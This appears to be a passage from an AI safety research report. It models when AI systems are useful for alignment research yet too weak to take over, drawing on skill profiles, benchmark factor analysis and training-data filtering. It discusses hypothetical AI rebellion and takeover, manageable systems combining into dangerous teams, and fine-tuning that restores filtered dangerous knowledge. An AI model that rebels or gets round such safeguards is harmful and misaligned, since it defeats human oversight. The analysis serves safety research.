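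The plan doesn't keep AI inside the region for good, though. Under full deference, as Redwood Research defines it, people would be in trouble if the AI turned out to be badly misaligned. An uneven profile might let people hand over the work at a lower level of general capability, where the essay expects alignment to be easier.

### The difference between two exponents

Let research follow a power mean with exponent p, and let danger follow one with exponent q on the same skills. With the earlier approximation for moderately uneven profiles, where m is the average skill and v the variance, the average cancels out:

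usefulness − danger ≈ (p − q)v/(2m)

A system can be in the region only if this difference is greater than the usefulness threshold minus the danger threshold. If the danger threshold is lower, the difference has to be positive, so the system must be uneven and p must be greater than q.

A system with skills of 0.9 and 0.3 has m = 0.6 and v = 0.09. If research follows the ordinary average (p = 1) and danger the harmonic mean (q = −1), the formula gives a difference of 2 × 0.09 ÷ 1.2 = 0.15. This is exact here, since usefulness is 0.60 and danger is 0.45. The system would be in the region even with a usefulness threshold of 0.55 and a danger threshold of 0.50.

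With the exponents swapped, the same system has a usefulness of 0.45 and a danger of 0.60. Its usefulness is below even the original threshold of 0.5, although an even system with the same average would be in the region. If p equals q, usefulness and danger are always equal, however uneven the system is.

The approximation always gives the difference the right sign, even where it gets the size wrong, because the power mean of an uneven profile rises with the exponent.

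### More than two skills

With five skills and the original thresholds, the choice of rules matters much more. The table shows the share of all possible profiles in the region.

| | Danger all-needed | Danger additive | Danger any-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research all-needed | 0.03 | 0.007 | 0.0003 |
| Research additive | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.008 |
| Research any-one | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.14 |

If one skill is enough for research but danger needs all five, a system is outside the region only if every skill is at or below 0.5 or every skill is at least 0.7. The share inside the region is 1 − 0.5⁵ − 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.97. If research needs all five skills but one is enough for danger, a system is inside the region only if every skill is between 0.5 and 0.7, and the share is 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.0003.

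Swapping the thresholds leaves the same three regions but makes them all larger, at 0.80, 0.34 and 0.04. A profile with more skills is more likely to include both a very high score and a very low one, but only if the skills vary independently. Skills that rise together would keep the shares closer to those for an even system.

Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, part of an essay on keeping AI a human tool, bases a policy proposal on something like the L-shape. The proposal would keep the "gate" closed to systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. If each property had a threshold of 0.7, the forbidden corner would take up only 0.3³ = 0.027 of the cube. But the essay also describes systems with two of the three properties as riskier than systems with one, and as likely to need major efforts to manage. Danger in this scheme therefore rises before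 all three properties are present, so the scheme is less strict than the all-needed rule.

Research could also follow a mixture of rules. Morris and colleagues suggest that an AI probably needs some minimal memory or planning ability to have much impact, even if its mathematical reasoning is excellent. Suppose research in the two-skill square follows the any-one rule but also requires at least 0.2 in each skill. If danger needs both skills, the region shrinks from 0.66 to 0.46, or from 0.30 to 0.18 with the thresholds swapped. The region of 0.01 for additive research doesn't change, because the weaker skill there is already at least 0.4.

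### How long a developer stays inside

A large region doesn't help a developer who passes through only a thin part of it. Suppose both skills improve by 0.1 a year. An even system takes two years to go from 0.5 to 0.7, whatever the rules. If planning is always 0.2 behind coding, the number of years in the region depends on the rules:

| | Danger all-needed | Danger additive | Danger any-one |
|---|---|---|---|
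| Research all-needed | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Research additive | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Research any-one | 4 | 3 | 2 |

If research needs both skills and either is enough for danger, a gap of 0.2 between the skills means the system becomes dangerous just as it becomes useful. With a gap of 0.3, it would become dangerous a year before it becomes useful. If instead either skill is enough for research and danger needs both, a gap of 0.2 doubles the time the system is useful but not yet dangerous, from two years to four.

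When research and danger follow the same rule, the uneven system spends two years in the region, as does an even system with the same average. The uneven system enters and leaves a year later than the even one under the all-needed rule, and a year earlier under the any-one rule.

### Whether jaggedness lowers risk

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote, in answer to a question, that more jagged capabilities would lower his estimate of the risk from superintelligence and less jagged ones would raise it. One reader replied that jaggedness probably makes danger arrive sooner, because an AI needs only one superhuman ability, such as hacking or persuasion, if that ability is enough to win.

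Another reader thought neither view was justified, since nobody knows which capabilities an AI would need to threaten humanity's existence. Jaggedness is good for safety if an AI needs more of them together than people think, but bad if it needs fewer, because low scores on skills that seem essential could then falsely reassure people.

The second reader is right about danger, but none of the three comments considers usefulness. A weakness that makes an AI less dangerous may also make it useless for safety research. In the table of years, jaggedness delays danger by a year if danger requires both skills. If research also requires both, jaggedness delays usefulness by the same amount, so people get no more time to work with a system that is both useful and manageable. They do get an extra year to prepare without its help.

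The effect of jaggedness on risk also depends on which skills are ahead. Mowshowitz listed a growing advantage in coding or AI research as something that would raise his estimate, so he doesn't think every kind of jaggedness lowers risk. A peak in AI research is a special case because the system could help improve its own weaker skills, which would shorten the time in every column of the table.

### Research and danger that need different skills

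So far, research and danger have used the same skills. Suppose instead that research uses coding and judgement, while danger uses coding and secrecy. The table gives the share of profiles in the region when research needs both of its skills.

| Thresholds | Danger rule | Same two skills | One in common | None in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful at 0.5, dangerous at 0.7 | All-needed | 0.160 | 0.205 | 0.228 |
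| Useful at 0.5, dangerous at 0.7 | Any-one | 0.040 | 0.070 | 0.123 |
| Useful at 0.7, dangerous at 0.5 | All-needed | 0 | 0.045 | 0.068 |
| Useful at 0.7, dangerous at 0.5 | Any-one | 0 | 0 | 0.023 |

With the thresholds swapped, there is a region where systems are useful but not dangerous if research and danger require different skills, even though both follow the all-needed rule. For example, a system with 0.9 in coding, 0.9 in judgement and 0.2 in secrecy is useful, but it can't carry out a dangerous plan. Strengths therefore need to compensate for weaknesses more readily in research than in danger only when both require the same skills.

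If coding alone is enough for danger, the region is empty again. However weak the system is in secrecy, it needs more than 0.7 in coding to be useful and less than 0.5 to be manageable.

Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes limiting only the most dangerous capabilities and encouraging the most helpful ones, instead of banning everything above some general level. That works best if the two sets have little in common. But Redwood Research raises the possibility that an AI could take over without every skill needed to fully automate safety work. If research needs coding and judgement but danger needs only coding, the region has an area of 0.10 with the original thresholds and disappears when they are swapped.

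Some skills may reduce danger. Coey warns about an AI that explains bioweapons well but can't tell whether the person asking means harm, and Morris and colleagues describe a model that is good at hacking but easy to jailbreak. In such cases the dangerous corner of the square moves from the top right to the bottom right, where the harmful skill is high and the protective one is low. A developer could then make the system safer by improving the protective skill. This applies to misuse by people the AI would refuse if that skill were stronger, and much less to a misaligned AI.

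### When someone else supplies a skill

In the coding and planning example, if research and danger each require both skills and a person can do all the planning, the region's area depends on who gets that person's help.

| Who gets help with planning | Useful at 0.5, dangerous at 0.7 | Useful at 0.7, dangerous at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.16 | 0 |
| Researchers only | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Attackers only | 0.10 | 0 |
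| Both | 0.20 | 0 |

If researchers have someone who can plan and attackers don't, an AI that codes well but plans badly is useful to the researchers and of little use to the attackers. With the thresholds swapped, this is the only arrangement that leaves any region. It depends on keeping the model secure and controlling who can use it, because an attacker who steals it may already have an accomplice who can plan.

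Redwood Research expects that people can fill in for early AIs on some work, such as strategic decisions, until later AIs can take it over. It also warns that human labour could quickly become too slow to compete. Researchers would then face pressure to hand over the planning too, and the region's area would fall back towards 0.16 or 0.10.

Other AI systems can supply a skill as well. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that general intelligence may first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone. In their example, one agent organises a financial report while others find the documents, extract the figures and run the analysis. Agents could also pass narrow tasks to people, including physical work, and still set the goals themselves.

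The L-shape is the largest manageable area, but systems inside it can form a dangerous team. Suppose one system scores 0.9 in coding and 0.4 in planning, and another has the opposite scores. If danger needs both skills, each system's level is its lower score, 0.4, so each is manageable. A team that gives each task to the better system has 0.9 in both skills and is dangerous. Two manageable systems picked at random from the L-shape have an 11% chance of forming a dangerous team, and ten have an 86% chance. Under the any-one rule, a team of manageable systems stays manageable, because the team's highest skill is the highest skill of one of its members.

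These figures are for agents that coordinate perfectly, which real agents may not do. Tomašev and colleagues think a better method of distributing tasks could suddenly increase what a group can do, and that people might not recognise this immediately. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and how quickly new collaborations produce new abilities.

*Keep the Future Human* treats combined systems more favourably. It would allow systems that are highly general and capable as a whole, as long as no component comes close to having all three properties and people can monitor how the parts work together. Tomašev and colleagues agree that developers who deliberately build a modular system have a chance to include safeguards. They are more worried about groups that form spontaneously, for which no single developer may be responsible.

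### Areas, probabilities and moving thresholds

An area of 0.41 doesn't mean that a real AI has a 41% chance of being useful and manageable, because developers don't choose systems at random from the square. If skills usually rise together, most real systems will be near the diagonal.

The areas also depend on the scale. If evaluators square every score, the thresholds become 0.25 and 0.49, and every system stays on the same side of each threshold under the all-needed and any-one rules. But the area rises from 0.16 to 0.30 when research and danger both follow the all-needed rule, and falls from 0.24 to 0.18 when both follow the any-one rule, so the smaller region becomes the larger one. At least under these two rules, whether a region exists is a more reliable result than its size.

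The list of required skills can also change. Coey expects people to construct new sequences consisting only of tasks AI does well. If someone finds a dangerous plan that doesn't need planning skill, the region changes just as it would if an accomplice had supplied that skill. Researchers can likewise reorganise their projects around an AI's strengths.

Nobody knows exactly where the thresholds are, and Carlsmith notes that it may be too hard to tell when AI is in the sweet spot. He also describes vulnerability as a matter of degree, saying it increases when AIs have more ways to disempower humanity or need less coordination to do it. In a comment on the essay, John Wentworth objected that each developer has its own limit on what it can deploy safely, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. A careless company may be unable to manage a system that a careful one could.

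A developer who is unsure of the danger threshold can leave a margin, for example by stopping at 0.6 instead of 0.7. If research follows the any-one rule and danger the all-needed rule, this shrinks the region only from 0.66 to 0.59. If the rules are reversed, the region shrinks from 0.04 to 0.01, a loss of three-quarters. Better defences also help proportionally more when the rules are reversed. Raising the danger threshold to 0.8 more than doubles the region in that case, from 0.04 to 0.09, but enlarges it only from 0.66 to 0.71 in the first case.

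## How far skills rise together, and whether one can be raised or held down alone

Every power-mean rule gives the same level if a system's skills are all equal. Otherwise, each rule gives a level between the weakest skill and the strongest, so two rules can differ by at most the gap between those skills. If that gap is 0.05 and the thresholds for usefulness and danger are 0.2 apart, the choice of rule rarely matters. If the gap is 0.5, the choice can decide whether the system is useful, dangerous, both or neither.

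### A general factor in benchmark scores

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists study this pattern by using factor analysis to look for a few underlying quantities that could explain many scores. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between test-takers, then the sum that captures the most of what is left, and so on.

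Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies the second method to data from the 39 benchmarks in the organisation's capability index. The first component captures about half the variation, and all its weights are positive, so a model with a high value tends to be good at everything. The second component is barely distinguishable from noise. It favours models that are good at operating computers and doing office tasks but weaker at video, visual puzzles and the hardest mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

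The size of the general factor depends on the tests. In *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), the first component captured 79% of the variation across 96 entries with scores on all twelve benchmarks of a public leaderboard from July 2026. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor captured 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks, and treats this as a limitation of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. On the cognitive tasks in *CogBattery* (2026), the first component captured only 39% across 54 models, and the main analysis found two dimensions.

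Zhu also tested whether one number is enough to predict a model's other scores, leaving out one benchmark at a time and concentrating on four that imitate paid work or tool use. A model's average on the remaining benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in the missing scores. Three factors explained 81%, but this small advantage reversed when Zhu used a different family of prediction methods. A single index probably misses some of the information in benchmark scores, but not much.

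Even strongly correlated skills can be far apart in a particular model. If two skills each have a standard deviation of 1 across models and a correlation of r, the difference between them has a standard deviation of:

√(2(1 − r))

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category. Treating these roughly as ordinary correlations, a model's standardized scores on two benchmarks would typically differ by about 0.8 standard deviations if the benchmarks are from different categories and 0.65 if they are from the same one. Even with a correlation of 0.95, the scores would typically differ by about 0.3 standard deviations.

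Some of the correlation arises because the models were released at different times. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which makes benchmarks look more closely related than they would among current models. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half the variation in the general factor. Removing the trend over time lowered that factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the margin of error included no change.

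New training methods may also weaken the correlation between skills. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tracks four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The first component captured 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. Krakauer gives 40 to 60% as typical of human test results. The two groups had only eight and four models, so the fall is weak evidence at most.

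### Why a strong general factor can hide a lagging skill

Factor analysis shows whether skills rise together, but not whether they are at the same level. Researchers usually first rescale every benchmark to have the same mean and spread, which removes any constant difference between skills. If every model's research judgement were exactly 0.3 behind its coding, the two would be perfectly correlated and a single factor would explain all the variation in both, so the analysis would not show the gap.

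Comparing models with people makes differences between a model's skills easier to see. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern, a contrast that an analysis of models alone can't reveal.

Benchmarks also tend to test skills that are easy to score. In the *TASTE* experiment, models that led on other tests were close to chance at picking the better of two research proposals. If a set of benchmarks does not test research judgement, or the ability to act without people noticing, its general factor is weak evidence of how fast that skill is improving.

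Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and they rise together because customers want models that do everything and developers work to improve each one. Developers could then raise or hold down one skill without changing the rest.

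Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models at the time weren't exceptional at advanced mathematics. Companies' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, though training on that data could also improve other skills. A benchmark of some unusual skill would be a better test, but people outside the companies don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't tell which skills are unusual for it.

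### The lagging-skill calculation

Suppose two skills rise together, one at level x and the other always g behind, at x − g. The combined level is x if either skill is enough for the task and x − g if the task needs both. A weighted average that gives the lagging skill weight w is x − wg, which matches the first case when w = 0 and the second when w = 1.

Let w_R be the lagging skill's weight in research and w_D its weight in danger. The system becomes useful when the leading skill reaches u + w_R g, and dangerous when it reaches d + w_D g. The useful-but-manageable stretch is the difference:

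d − u + (w_D − w_R)g

With u = 0.5, d = 0.7 and g = 0.3, this gives:

| Research needs | Danger needs | Length of the stretch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both skills | Both skills | d − u | 0.2 |
| Either skill | Either skill | d − u | 0.2 |
| Both skills | Either skill | d − u − g | None |
| Either skill | Both skills | d − u + g | 0.5 |

In the third row, the system becomes dangerous when its leading skill reaches 0.7 but isn't useful for research until that skill reaches 0.8. If research depended on the average of the two skills instead of requiring both, the lag would count half as much, and the range where the system is dangerous but not useful would shrink from 0.1 to 0.05.

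The calculation also works for a skill that matters only to research or only to danger. A lag in judgement shortens the stretch by the full amount of the lag if only research depends on judgement, and a lag in secrecy lengthens it by the full amount if only danger depends on secrecy.

### Whether an AI could solve alignment but be unable to rebel

In a 2021 debate with the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that useful skills can arrive long before full generality. Programs had mastered chess, Go and protein folding with far less general ability than people had expected. Ngo expected this pattern to continue until after AIs were superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other office jobs and many kinds of scientific research.

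Ngo also compared people with chimpanzees. He thought chimpanzees fall so far short of people mainly because evolution didn't shape their general intelligence for skills such as developing technology. On that view, an AI gets good at the skills it is trained for and doesn't automatically get good at everything else. One participant objected that predicting the world and influencing it may be much more alike than living in a chimpanzee group and doing science are. If so, an AI trained for science would pick up more of the dangerous skills.

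Yudkowsky could believe that an AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended, but not that one might design advanced nanomachinery before then. He considered these very different orders of problem, and thought only the second led to decisive power. Ngo's forecast that AI would excel early at mathematics and programming has held up well. But today's leading models in those fields are general-purpose systems, quite unlike the chess and Go programs he started from.

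A dispute in October 2025 was more directly about alignment research. Ryan Greenblatt had described hypothetical AIs that outperform top human experts in AI development, safety research, philosophy and most other research that people can do on a computer. He thought these AIs probably wouldn't be wildly superhuman in general, because he didn't expect any skill they needed to lag far behind the others. In this report's terms, he expected g to be modest.

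Joe Rogero replied that those abilities might already be enough to take over the world, given how fast AIs run and how many copies there can be. An AI that spent the equivalent of years studying what motivates AIs would also probably discover that its own goals differed from its developers'. Rogero doubted that any AI could solve alignment yet be unable to rebel or to design a successor that could. If such a range of capability existed, he expected that it would be hard to hit and that companies would go straight past it.

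A small lag doesn't answer that objection. If solving alignment takes more capability than taking over, u is above d, and the stretch is empty even with no lag when research and danger follow the same rule. Greenblatt said he wasn't arguing that AIs too weak to rebel could fully automate safety work. He hoped people could get a lot of help from weaker AIs while keeping them under control, and use it to align the stronger AIs that would then do the work. At that stage, safety would depend on the AIs' goals rather than their weakness.

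Both men could therefore be right about the stretch. Suppose an AI needs a level of 0.5 to help substantially, 0.7 to rebel successfully and 0.8 for full automation. Then there is a stretch of 0.2 in which it can help substantially but can't yet rebel successfully. There is no such stretch for full automation, because the AI reaches the level needed to rebel first.

Rogero and Greenblatt disagreed mainly about what assistance can achieve. Rogero didn't think AIs could make meaningful progress on alignment without being catastrophically capable, and he thought partial alignment makes an AI almost no safer until the problem is nearly solved. Greenblatt had an easier goal, which was for AIs only somewhat more capable than top experts to pursue what people intend when doing safety work. He thought this required much less than a complete grasp of human values. One commenter added that the range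 would shrink if alignment took breakthroughs of genius and not just a lot of ordinary work.

These answers imply different usefulness thresholds. The August 2026 experiment with automated researchers supports Greenblatt's view that weaker AIs can help, but it provides little evidence against Rogero's view of the hardest part.

### Bringing the lagging skills forward

In the Redwood Research essay on deferring to AIs, Greenblatt proposes deliberately shaping AIs' mix of skills so that they can fully automate safety work earlier, relative to when they reach even more dangerous milestones. The skills he expects to limit safety work include messy conceptual research, anticipating safety problems, and making good strategic decisions when feedback is poor. He doubts that companies will give these skills enough attention by default, because commercial success depends more on work whose results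 people can check quickly.

He suggests fairly ordinary ways to raise these skills. Developers could train models on tasks that are easy to score but draw on the same kind of judgement, such as forecasting, or making decisions in games where the right model of the situation is very uncertain. They could pay people to produce examples and feedback in the fields that matter. They could also run experiments to find which kinds of training improve the target skill, then do more of those.

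By this calculation, whether closing the gap helps depends on which skills research and danger require. If research requires both skills and danger requires only the leading one, closing the gap lengthens the stretch between usefulness and danger by the amount closed. If each requires both skills, closing the gap brings usefulness and danger forward together and leaves the stretch unchanged. If danger requires both skills and research requires only one, closing the gap shortens the stretch. Greenblatt's plan is therefore most valuable if safety work depends on skills that a takeover doesn't require. He raises this possibility but thinks it is unlikely to result in a takeover before safety work is fully automated.

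Training can also spill over into other skills. Suppose it raises the lagging skill by b and the leading skill by a fraction s of that. The gap then shrinks by (1 − s)b. In the example with no stretch, the gap has to shrink by more than 0.1 before a stretch appears. The lagging skill must therefore gain just over 0.1 if nothing spills over, and just over 0.2 if half the gain does. If the leading skill gains as much as the lagging one, the gap stays the same and no stretch appears, however much training is done.

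Greenblatt's most serious caveat is that safety research may require a skill that would greatly improve many others. Some safety questions have little data, so an AI might need to learn from a few examples as efficiently as the best human experts do. An AI that could do this, and could also train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime, might quickly become superhuman at most things. Greenblatt guesses that safety work doesn't require such efficient learning, but he isn't confident and has no solution if it does.

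He also warns that the limiting skills may be hard to identify in advance, and that making AIs more useful in general would speed up AI progress. Deciding how to improve an AI's judgement safely may take good judgement, so he would leave the main decisions about such improvements to people until AIs are better at making them.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, are optimistic about changing the order in which skills arrive. They argue that even a small boost could put a capability that reduces risk ahead of the one that creates it. Their methods include collecting specialised data, building better tests, and persuading companies to give important uses more computing power. A single group can often speed up a helpful capability without anyone else's agreement, which is one advantage over slowing down dangerous ones.

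They judge, without measurements, that the room for acceleration may be only weeks or months for the most profitable uses, but many months or even years for neglected ones. If skills rise by 0.1 a year, narrowing the gap by 0.1 means bringing the lagging skill forward by a year. If they rise by 0.4 a year, bringing it forward by three months is enough. Fast progress makes a small head start more valuable, but it also shortens the time people have to use it. At 0.4 a year, skills cross even a stretch of 0.2 in only six months.

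### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Experiments have more directly tested the opposite approach, holding a skill down. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, leaving out text about biology that could be relevant to weapons. A list of keywords flagged suspicious documents, and in one version a small classifier then decided which of those to keep. The stricter version removed everything the keywords flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage.

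The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. On one test of the unwanted knowledge that didn't let models compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But keywords are a crude filter, so the stricter version must also have removed a lot of harmless biology, and standard benchmarks might miss some of the effects.

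The missing knowledge was also fairly hard to restore. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore it by fine-tuning the finished models, or training them further, on text about the missing subjects. The models withstood 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens, or pieces of text. Their resistance was more than ten times that achieved by the comparison methods, which suppress knowledge after the main training.

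In absolute terms, it isn't a strong barrier. Each attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run a short attack could easily run a longer one. They expect good data to be harder to get. The harmless substitute data and tests they used cost over $200,000 to produce.

The filter also removed knowledge but left the ability to use it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. A search tool or an informed accomplice could therefore supply much of what the filter took away. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, reduced this problem, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages when both were used at once.

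Later experiments used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. This reduced medical ability as much as removing documents did, with less harm to other abilities. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. For the largest, it slowed progress on medical text as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would.

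The removal is less permanent than that figure suggests. According to *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), withholding data delays a capability by a predictable amount, because a model learns much of the skill from the rest of its training data. As models improve, a filtered model falls further behind an unfiltered one, but it also needs less of the missing data to catch up. The paper cites earlier work in which fine-tuning restored full performance with less than 0.2% as much text as the original training, and larger models needed an even smaller share.

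*DETER* (2026) tests a method that suppresses medical knowledge during the main training. The fine-tuning needed to undo the suppression rose more than fivefold from the smallest model to the largest, and the method's advantage over filtering grew with size. A method applied after training was about as easy to undo as filtering at every size. This result conflicts with the large advantage O'Brien and colleagues found for filtering, though they compared filtering with different methods, tested a different subject and measured knowledge differently. It is still uncertain how well filtering withstands fine-tuning, particularly in models much larger than any in these experiments.

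In the lagging-skill calculation, filtering deliberately delays a skill. If that skill is necessary for danger but not for research, a delay of g lengthens the stretch from d − u to d − u + g. An attacker who fully restores the skill by fine-tuning the model removes the extra g. Unless the model is stolen, this is a smaller problem for one a company keeps on its own computers than for one anybody can download.

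### When removing one skill is enough

Suppose a system scores 0.9 in coding and 0.8 in biology, and a filter lowers biology to 0.2. If a catastrophe requires both skills, the danger level falls from 0.8 to 0.2. If either skill is enough, the danger level stays at 0.9, and the developer would have to hold down coding as well. Filtering biology does very little harm to alignment research, but holding down coding would make the system much less useful for running experiments.

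The rule also determines how reliable each removal has to be. Suppose a developer removes three skills, and each removal has an independent 80% chance of lasting. If every route to catastrophe needs all three skills, only one removal has to last, which has a 1 − 0.2³, or about 99%, chance of happening. If any one of the skills is enough for catastrophe, all three removals have to last, and the chance falls to 0.8³, or about 51%. The removals may not be independent, since an attacker who can reverse one could probably use the same method on the others.

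O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small part of that data, but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. Broad skills are probably hard to filter out for a similar reason. A developer can leave out papers about dangerous viruses, but planning appears in many kinds of text, from software projects to novels. In the earlier example of a blocking set, planning was the only skill whose absence closed all three routes. It may also be among the hardest to filter out, and removing it would harm research.
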